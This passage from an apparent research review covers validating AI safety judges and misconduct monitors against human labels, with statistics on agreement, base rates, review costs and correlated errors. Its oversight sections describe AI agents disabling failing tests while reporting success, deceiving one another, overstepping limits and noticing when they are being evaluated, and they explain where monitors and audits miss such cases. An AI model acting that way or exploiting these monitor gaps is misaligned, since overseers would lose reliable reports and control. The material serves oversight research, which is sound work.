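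The three models failed narrowly among Latinx raters, the group where the test was hardest to pass, so this result doesn't prove that they misjudge what Latinx people find unsafe. Human alpha was 0.25 among Latinx raters, the highest of any group, so the test allowed a loss of only 0.075, compared with 0.086 among White raters, whose alpha was 0.14. Omar and colleagues also kept all 123 raters, including the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues had removed. None of those 19 was Latinx, so Latinx raters may have given fewer careless labels than other groups. That can't fully explain their higher agreement, because Aroyo and colleagues found it even after removing the 19.

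The passes in other groups also call for caution, because human alpha was below 0.20 in eight of the 13 groups. A pass in those eight is little evidence that the judge represents the group. A developer who needs to know whether a judge represents Latinx users should collect more conversations labeled by Latinx users.

Earlier research is inconsistent about whose harm judgments models match. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reviews studies that each used a single dataset. One found that GPT-4 matched no group on DICES clearly better than the others, while another found that models matched White people and women better when rating offensiveness and politeness. The paper's own tests on several datasets showed better agreement with White than with Black annotators. All these models are now old, and the conflicting results are a reason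 for developers to test their current judge on their own content.

Results for hate speech and abuse also differ. On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, where human alpha is 0.53, Omar and colleagues found that no model passed with the default prompt. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, lowered alpha to 0.50, which is within the allowed loss of 0.047. They failed because the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss above that limit.

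ConvAbuse covers the severity of abuse in conversations with chatbots. Human alpha is 0.72, and several models passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha slightly to 0.73, but the small Gemma 3-4B lowered it to 0.41, so some models are poor replacements even where human agreement is high.

### When experts disagree about safety

A developer may try to avoid differences in public opinion by asking experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts provide a consistent reference. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute session practising with the rating scales, three psychiatrists separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written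 it.

The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. For the severity of potential harm it was 0.186. Averaging several experts' ratings helps, according to the standard formula

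$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the ICC for one expert and $k$ is the number of experts. For severity, three psychiatrists reach 0.41. It would take seven to reach 0.60, the usual minimum for good reliability, and 16 to reach it for boundaries.

The psychiatrists disagreed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD. Some of the disagreement followed a clear pattern. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of replies a 2 for boundaries, because the replies didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96 per cent of cases, and averaging those scores to 3 would represent neither view.

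Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a defensible clinical position. This is a good argument if the labels are meant to record professional opinion. But a developer can write a policy that requires the reminder, and then anyone can check whether a reply contains it. The psychiatrists' disagreement is useful when the developer decides whether to adopt that policy.

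The study probably understates how much experts agree about harm in general. It involved three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and each rated every reply only once, so nobody knows how consistently each would rate the same reply. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales, first describing 5 as the best score on every factor but later treating high harm scores as more harmful. If 5 was the best score, the psychiatrists considered most replies fairly safe, and reliability would be low partly because the replies differed so little in harm.

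Agreement with one expert is therefore weak evidence that a judge model is reliable. A judge that matched the first psychiatrist's ratings on boundaries would look far too strict to the second. A replacement test wouldn't help either, because alpha reached 0.20 on only one of the eight factors, active listening. Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting reliability for each factor and having experts state their approach before they start rating, so that developers can keep the ratings from each approach separate.

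### Checking safety judges against human labels

Safety judges often have high overall agreement with people, but they can err in opposite directions. *SARSteer* (2025) reports 90.8 per cent agreement on 500 replies from models that take audio input, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports 93 per cent on 200 text replies. The judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged 43 harmless replies and missed only three harmful ones, because it reacted to dangerous topics even when the reply was safe. GPT-4o mini, the judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tended to miss harm.

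Both papers argue that these errors make their own safety methods look less effective than they are. That follows only if the judge errs at similar rates on every system in the comparison. The judge may raise more false alarms on a model that explains why it refuses a dangerous request than on one that simply declines, even if both are equally safe.

*MUSE* (2026) found a kappa of 0.61 between a GPT-5.2 judge and human labels, and 0.56 between two people. When the researchers drew the line between safe and unsafe replies differently, the judge's kappa fell to 0.57 and the kappa between people rose to 0.69. Whether the judge seemed as good as a person therefore depended on where they drew that line, but the human figures come from only 50 replies.

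*IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual annotators check GPT-4o's labels on 3,000 replies, mostly in South Asian languages, and found a kappa of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised it to 0.67. This small rise is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that many of the disagreements were borderline cases.

An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between types of harm. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges agreed with human raters 62 to 71 per cent of the time overall, but less than 60 per cent of the time on self-harm. Psychiatrists also disagree strongly about self-harm, so judge error may not fully explain the low agreement. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three widely used safety judges and found kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66 between them. One judge flagged far fewer replies about cyberattacks and financial crime than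 the other two, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. A developer who switched judges could therefore see the reported rate of cybercrime replies change even if the chatbot stayed the same.

The style of a reply can also affect a judge's accuracy. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, used a model to rewrite 100 replies in three other styles while keeping their meaning. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Bullet points made the four judges slightly more accurate, but another style raised the share of harmful replies that one judge missed from 12 to 36 per cent, and raised it by 10 and 20 points for two others. The fourth judge missed slightly fewer harmful replies but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Only 50 of the replies were harmful, so each accounts for two percentage points, but an increase of 24 points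 is too large to dismiss as chance.

Judges can fail more seriously on new kinds of content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies from adversarial safety tests, which differ from the harmful replies the judges were trained on. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges did little better than guessing on some models' output. The average scores of several judges didn't clearly correlate with human ratings either. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they can handle unfamiliar content.

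Many of these judges are small or date from 2024, so current frontier models may do better. A developer still needs to check its own judge on each type of harm, language and style it expects, and repeat the check when the content changes.

### Why most flags can be wrong when harm is rare

Most validation samples contain far more harm than ordinary use does. In the earlier example with 1 per cent harmful replies, annotators who were right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of reply were correct in only 16 per cent of their "harmful" labels. A judge model with the same accuracy has the same problem. Out of 10,000 replies, it will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags will be correct. In general,

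$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,q}{s\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of replies that are harmful, $s$ is the share of harmful replies the judge catches and $f$ is the share of harmless replies it flags. For half the flags to be correct in this example, the judge would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of harmless replies.

The share of a judge's harm flags that are correct depends on how common harmful replies are in the sample. In *SARSteer*, people labelled 37 per cent of 500 replies harmful. The judge flagged 98.4 per cent of the harmful replies and 13.7 per cent of the harmless ones, so 81 per cent of its flags were correct. If 1 per cent of replies were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. The actual figure might be higher, because ordinary harmless replies are probably easier to recognise than those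 in a safety test.

Samples chosen by the judge's verdict can also mislead. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people checked 76 replies that a judge had flagged and 76 that it had cleared. They called about 11 per cent of the flagged replies safe and 1.7 per cent of the cleared ones unsafe, which makes the judge look cautious. But if it flagged only 100 of 10,000 replies in ordinary use, the same percentages would mean 89 harmful replies caught and about 165 missed. The 1.7 per cent is roughly one reply out of 76, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. To learn how much harm a judge misses, a developer has to check many more of the replies it clears.

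### Deciding which replies people should review

The relative cost of errors determines what the developer should do with a flag. Suppose, as in the specification for the antidepressant answers, that missing a harmful reply is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and that a human review costs a fifth as much as blocking a harmless reply. If blocking a harmless reply costs 1 unit, the three ways of using the judge with 590 flags cost:

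- 400 units with no filter, because all 100 harmful replies get through.
- 515 units if the filter blocks every flagged reply, because it blocks 495 harmless replies and misses five harmful ones.
- 138 units if people review every flag and decide correctly, because 590 reviews cost 118 and the five missed replies cost 20.

Automatically blocking what the judge flags is worse than having no filter, even though the judge is 95 per cent accurate. The judge is useful for selecting what people review.

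If a judge returns a probability of harm, $p$, replies can be sorted into those to allow, block or review. Allowing a reply has an expected loss of $4p$, blocking it has one of $1-p$, and reviewing it has one of 0.2. Review therefore has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.80. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 4, the lower limit falls to 0.01. The table applies both rules to an invented set of 10,000 replies.

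| Probability of harm | Replies | Harmful replies | If a miss costs 4 | If a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9,000 | 2 | Allow | Allow |
| 1% to 5% | 505 | 8 | Allow | Review |
| 5% to 20% | 350 | 25 | Review | Review |
| 20% to 80% | 100 | 25 | Review | Review |
| Above 80% | 45 | 40 | Block | Block |

Raising the penalty for a miss from 4 to 20 increases the share of replies sent to people from 4.5 to 9.6 per cent and reduces missed replies from ten to two. A developer might use the higher penalty for suicide and the lower one for mild insults.

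This works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate. People should find harm in about 10 per cent of the replies to which the judge gives a 10 per cent chance of harm. The developer has to check this against human labels for replies from ordinary use, because probabilities that were accurate on a balanced sample will be far too high when harm is rare.

Some projects use disagreement between judges instead. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, a person decided every case on which two judge models disagreed. Another person then reviewed the combined set to remove false alarms. Disagreement is a convenient signal when the judges don't give reliable probabilities, but people should also check a random sample of the replies that both judges clear, to find harm that both missed.

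The cost calculation also assumes that reviewers decide correctly. For a policy with clear rules, one trained reviewer may be enough. The psychiatrists differed most on replies about suicide or psychosis, where a second reviewer could easily reach the opposite verdict. Jafari and colleagues suggest responding to such disagreement with more cautious system behaviour or further human review, instead of averaging it out.

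## Oversight labels

Human review is a weaker safeguard when the item is an AI agent's work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program run faster. The agent takes 600 steps, changes 40 files and reports that all the tests pass, but at step 412 it switched off a test that kept failing. A reviewer who reads the report and skims the log will probably approve the work. If that approval becomes the reference label, a judge model that correctly flags the disabled test will be marked wrong.

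Training can make such cases more common, because an agent trained on favourable verdicts may learn to write reports that look good. A judge that is the same model as the agent, or has had similar training, may also miss the same things the agent misses.

*Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer can be deception or just a mistake, and that the transcript alone may not show which. A codebook can avoid part of this problem by defining labels for behavior the transcript does show, such as whether the agent reported a test result it never obtained. Intent can then have a separate label.

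### Monitoring agent transcripts

Agreement between monitors and people varies widely. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that bypassed an intended workflow by doing one another favours. Two of the researchers labelled 50 tasks separately, then settled their differences without seeing the judge model's labels. Kappa between the judge's labels and the settled labels was 0.97 for what the agent did, 0.92 for whether another agent had asked it directly, and 0.83 for whether a favour was requested or volunteered. The judge made one error in 50 on the agent's action, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11 per cent. The description of this check omits how often the two researchers initially agreed, so we can't tell whether the judge did as well as a second person.

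In *Lies We Can See* (2026), two people and a judge model marked 23 kinds of behaviour in 48 logs of agents deceiving one another in simulated social situations. Kappa was 0.79 between the two people and 0.71 between people and the judge. The paper concludes that the judge is close enough to substitute for human annotators, but this depends on whether a kappa 0.08 lower is acceptable for the intended use.

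In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), people who judged whether agents were acting unethically agreed more with GPT-5-mini's labels (alpha = 0.62) than with one another. This is encouraging, but 0.62 is below the customary minimum of 0.667. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a weaker result from comparing one person with one model on 56 steps from eight transcripts. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person found it in 11 (agreement kappa = 0.22). With only one human annotator, it is impossible to tell whether the problem was the model, the person or the codebook.

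Rare violations make these figures harder to interpret, as they do for harm labels. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested judges on coding agents that overstepped their limits. For Gemini 3 Flash, kappa was 0.85 on reading files but about −0.01 and −0.02 on two other measures. The paper attributes the low values largely to the rarity of violations.

That explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that the judge is reliable. Suppose a person flags two runs out of 100 and the judge flags two different ones. They agree on 96 per cent of runs, and kappa is −0.02, but the judge has missed both violations the person flagged. The actual disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where the judges may have failed to keep track of the agent's total usage. A developer should therefore report results for long logs separately.

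OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a monitor that looks for deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. On an internal dataset, 81 per cent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84 per cent of deceptive conversations. The card does not give the size of the dataset or the level of agreement among the people who labelled it.

In a sample representing real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8 per cent of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1 per cent from GPT-5's reasoning version. The dataset's figures may not apply to this sample. If half the conversations in the dataset were deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the honest ones. Its rate of wrongly flagging honest responses must have been much lower in real use, because it flagged only 2.1 per cent of all GPT-5's responses. The two rates could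 match only if less than about a tenth of the dataset was deceptive. GPT-5's lower flag rate is good evidence of an improvement if the monitor makes similar errors on both models, but OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's accuracy for each.

### Scoring behaviour in alignment audits

Anthropic's *Petri* automates alignment audits, and Anthropic has used it in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One model probes another, a judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most concerning ones. If they read only those, they won't find misconduct that the judge scored as harmless.

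Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, tested the judge in a related Anthropic tool. They scored 40 transcripts by hand from 1 to 10 for how strongly each showed a given behaviour, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. The Spearman correlation between the human and model scores, which compares how two annotators rank the items, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The account of this test doesn't report how closely people agreed with each other.

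With 40 transcripts, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with about three for each, which is too few to show that the judge scores any particular behaviour well. Gupta and colleagues had refined the instructions by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped those models do best.

This correlation, like others, ignores constant differences between judge and human scores, which matters because Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A judge that added two points to every human score below 9 would keep almost the same ranking, but would raise every transcript that people scored 5 or 6 to 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by sorting scores into low, medium and high, and found the best agreement at the two extremes. The few large disagreements involved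 borderline behaviour or highly technical transcripts, where the human score isn't necessarily right.

### Grading work that people can't easily check

The published evidence is thinnest for work too difficult for ordinary reviewers, such as a long proof or unfamiliar research. One approach is to divide the work into parts that people can check. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a judge decide whether agents had achieved each subgoal of a task, and kappa with human labels was between 0.84 and 0.92. People could also label a subgoal "ambiguous". This shows that the judge can apply clear criteria, but not how it would do on a subgoal that people can't assess, or whether achieving every subgoal makes the whole piece of work sound.

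In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark answers to hard questions without an answer key. The researchers had the key, so they could see where the marks were wrong. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. It ranked the small Qwen model higher even though that model did worse on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 41 per cent right while the Llama model got 51 per cent.

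All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. This held after Goel and colleagues accounted for each model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect also appeared with models from other developers, so it is broader than a judge's bias toward its own style. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, and current judges are much stronger than the ones they tested.

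### When judges make the same mistakes

Two judges have correlated errors if they fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. Goel and colleagues start from a measure that resembles kappa:

$$k = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\mathrm{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. The paper's version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

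Suppose two judges each label 90 of 100 transcripts correctly, as either "violation" or "no violation". If their errors are unrelated, we would expect them both to be right on 81 and both wrong on one, so when they agree, they are right 99 per cent of the time. Now suppose they are both right on 86 and both wrong on six. They agree on 92 transcripts, compared with the 82 expected if their errors were unrelated, so the measure is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. When they agree, they are right 93 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than the 90 per cent for one judge alone.

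Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the scores were too high for models weaker than that one and too low for stronger models.

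*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the problem in recent judges that chose between pairs of answers. The table gives results for general questions (400 pairs from RewardBench) and safety (300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF).

| Judges | General: average judge right | General: majority right | General: error correlation | Safety: average judge right | Safety: majority right | Safety: error correlation |
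|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 71% | 0.20 | 65% | 69% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88% | 0.42 | 65% | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93% | 0.56 | 71% | 68% | 0.60 |
| Five open models and six frontier models | 78% | 92% | 0.19 | 67% | 71% | 0.25 |

Using judges from three different companies did not make their errors independent. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was right less often than the average single judge. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

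$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is their average error correlation. On the general questions, the three frontier judges carry about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Adding weaker judges raises this number, but the weaker judges also make more mistakes. The mixed panel did slightly worse than the three frontier judges on general questions and slightly better on safety. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that the best single judge beat the whole panel.

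Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so accurate judges appear to fail together. Suppose two judges and the reference are each wrong on 4 per cent of pairs, independently of one another. Both judges will appear about 92 per cent accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10 per cent of the reference labels at random hardly affected the correlation among ten open-model judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad reference labels made little difference. The figure for frontier judges is less certain. When several strong judges contradict a reference label, people should recheck it.

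Models can disagree often and still make correlated errors. Yang and Wang found that leading models of similar accuracy disagree on 16 to 38 per cent of test questions. Two judges that are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no items will disagree on 32 per cent if their errors are unrelated, and still on 16 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

The same problem affects any system that relies on several checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for a single safeguard.

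A second judge of a different kind may not catch the first judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge from another company. The paper doesn't establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or conventions missing from the rubric. A developer can check for a missing convention by adding it to the rubric and testing again. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, GPT-5.6 Sol is instructed to be sceptical when it rechecks cases already flagged as severe. This recheck can remove false alarms but can't find missed cases.

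### Checking a judge without trusted human labels

**Planted cases.** A developer can create transcripts in which the right answer is known. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom's scores separated the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. A planted label can therefore be wrong too, because a model may show a behaviour without being instructed to.

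OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a stricter test. The researchers change one thing in an agent's environment and check whether a monitor can find evidence in the agent's reasoning that the change affected the agent's behaviour. To pass, the monitor has to identify the cause of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Planted misconduct may be easier to spot than real misconduct, and it covers only what somebody thought to plant. Agents may also behave differently in tests, and Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 was frequently aware of being evaluated. Real cases are a useful supplement to planted ones. The independent evaluator METR built *MALT* (2025), a collection of manually reviewed transcripts, because it had no reliable reference for testing its monitors. The collection includes prompted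 and naturally occurring misconduct, as well as runs confirmed to be harmless. Small samples are a further limitation, since a monitor that catches all of 50 planted cases could still miss up to about 6 per cent of similar ones.

**Outcomes and later reports.** Later events sometimes show whether a verdict was right. If a judge approves a code change that later breaks the program, the approval was probably a mistake. But if the judge rejects a change, nobody uses it, so the developer may never learn whether it would have worked. Hidden flaws can also take years to appear.

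Reports from staff offer a quicker check. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months and sent human reviewers about 1,000 conversations that had moderate-severity alerts. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is good evidence that it catches misconduct people notice, but it doesn't show how often the monitor misses misconduct that people overlook. Catching those cases is the main reason to have a monitor.

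A developer can check quick human labels by giving experts a few hours, the original files and the ability to run the code, then counting how many labels they change. If they change 15 out of 100, a judge that disagrees with the quick labels on 15 per cent of items may be right every time. The sample should be random, and the experts shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.

More expertise doesn't always produce agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts relabelled long transcripts of agents working together. They agreed least when looking for invented facts, because their labels depended on how strictly each one treated small details. Tools that run a test or compare two files are safer aids than a language model, because experts may adopt the model's mistakes.

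**Logical consistency.** *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses only the judges' answers to work out how accurate they could be. If two judges disagree on 30 per cent of yes-or-no items, one of them is wrong on each of those items, so they can't both be more than 85 per cent accurate. This holds whether or not their errors are related. But the method raises no alarm when two judges always agree, even if both are always wrong.

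**Rebuilding the text from its label.** Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that uses no human labels. If a label captures something important about a text, a model given that label should be able to write similar texts. The test works as follows:

1. A model labels the original text, for example as "negative".
2. A model writes many new texts to fit that label, with a prompt that also describes the original's general subject, style and length.
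3. A program measures how similar the new texts are to the original and takes the average.
4. The label fails if this average is unusually low compared with the results for texts that a model wrote to fit the label.

The average in step 3 is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(y,\, f(\hat\beta)_i\big)$$

where $y$ is the original text, $\hat\beta$ is its label, and $f(\hat\beta)_i$ is one of the $N$ new texts. The cosine compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. Two other conditions must hold. When the model labels its own new texts, it must recover the intended label, at least 90 per cent of the time in Hansen's tests. Texts written for different labels must also be clearly different.

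These conditions exposed some unreliable labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote texts meant to be "mostly negative" on a five-point scale, but later gave them that label only 5 to 7 per cent of the time. The main test also rejected a label that wrongly marked a passage from a bank's annual report as discussing investments. On sentences from financial news, the test accepted 82 per cent of the model's labels where human annotators had agreed with one another, and 68 per cent where agreement was low.

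The test accepted some labels that contradicted the human ones, and Hansen suggests that the model had detected meaning that people missed. But a consistent misunderstanding could produce the same result. Suppose a model uses a definition of deception that requires a false statement, so it gives the label "honest" to a report that hides the disabled test. The "honest" reports it writes may look much like the original, and it will label them "honest" too. Hansen considers such matching errors unlikely, but here the same model both labels and writes, so one wrong definition would affect both steps.

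The test has further practical problems when applied to oversight labels. A one-word verdict contains too little information to rebuild a 600-step transcript, and a model may refuse to write harmful text that it can recognise. Hansen also found that the test sometimes rejected sensible labels. The test is better suited to finding unclear categories in short texts than to approving a monitor.

### Rechecking after a model change

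A validation result applies to a particular judge, prompt and kind of transcript. Hansen treats the model and prompt as a single unit, so changing either one requires a new test.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of items, which is useful here if the items also have human labels. Only the items on which the old and new judges differ can show which judge is better. Suppose that, on 300 transcripts, the new judge corrects 12 of the old one's errors but makes four new ones. This suggests an improvement, though a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the judges were equally good. The developer should also read the four new errors, because a judge that is better on average may have started to miss something serious.

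When the monitored model changes, its judge needs to be checked again on new transcripts, even if the judge stays the same. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models used the same codebook to label ten transcripts from a Claude model and ten from GPT-4o. Kappa for one pair of judges was 0.69 on the Claude transcripts and 0.86 on the GPT-4o transcripts. The samples are small, and the tasks may have differed, but agreement measured on one agent's transcripts can't be assumed to hold for another's.

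OpenAI found that monitors that read a chain of thought generally do better when the model writes longer reasoning, so a new model that reasons more briefly could be harder to monitor. OpenAI says it will report results from its monitorability tests in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and it has added results to the cards of several older models. Those tests can show that monitoring has become harder in general, but not whether a developer's own monitor still works. To check that, the developer needs a new random sample with human labels.
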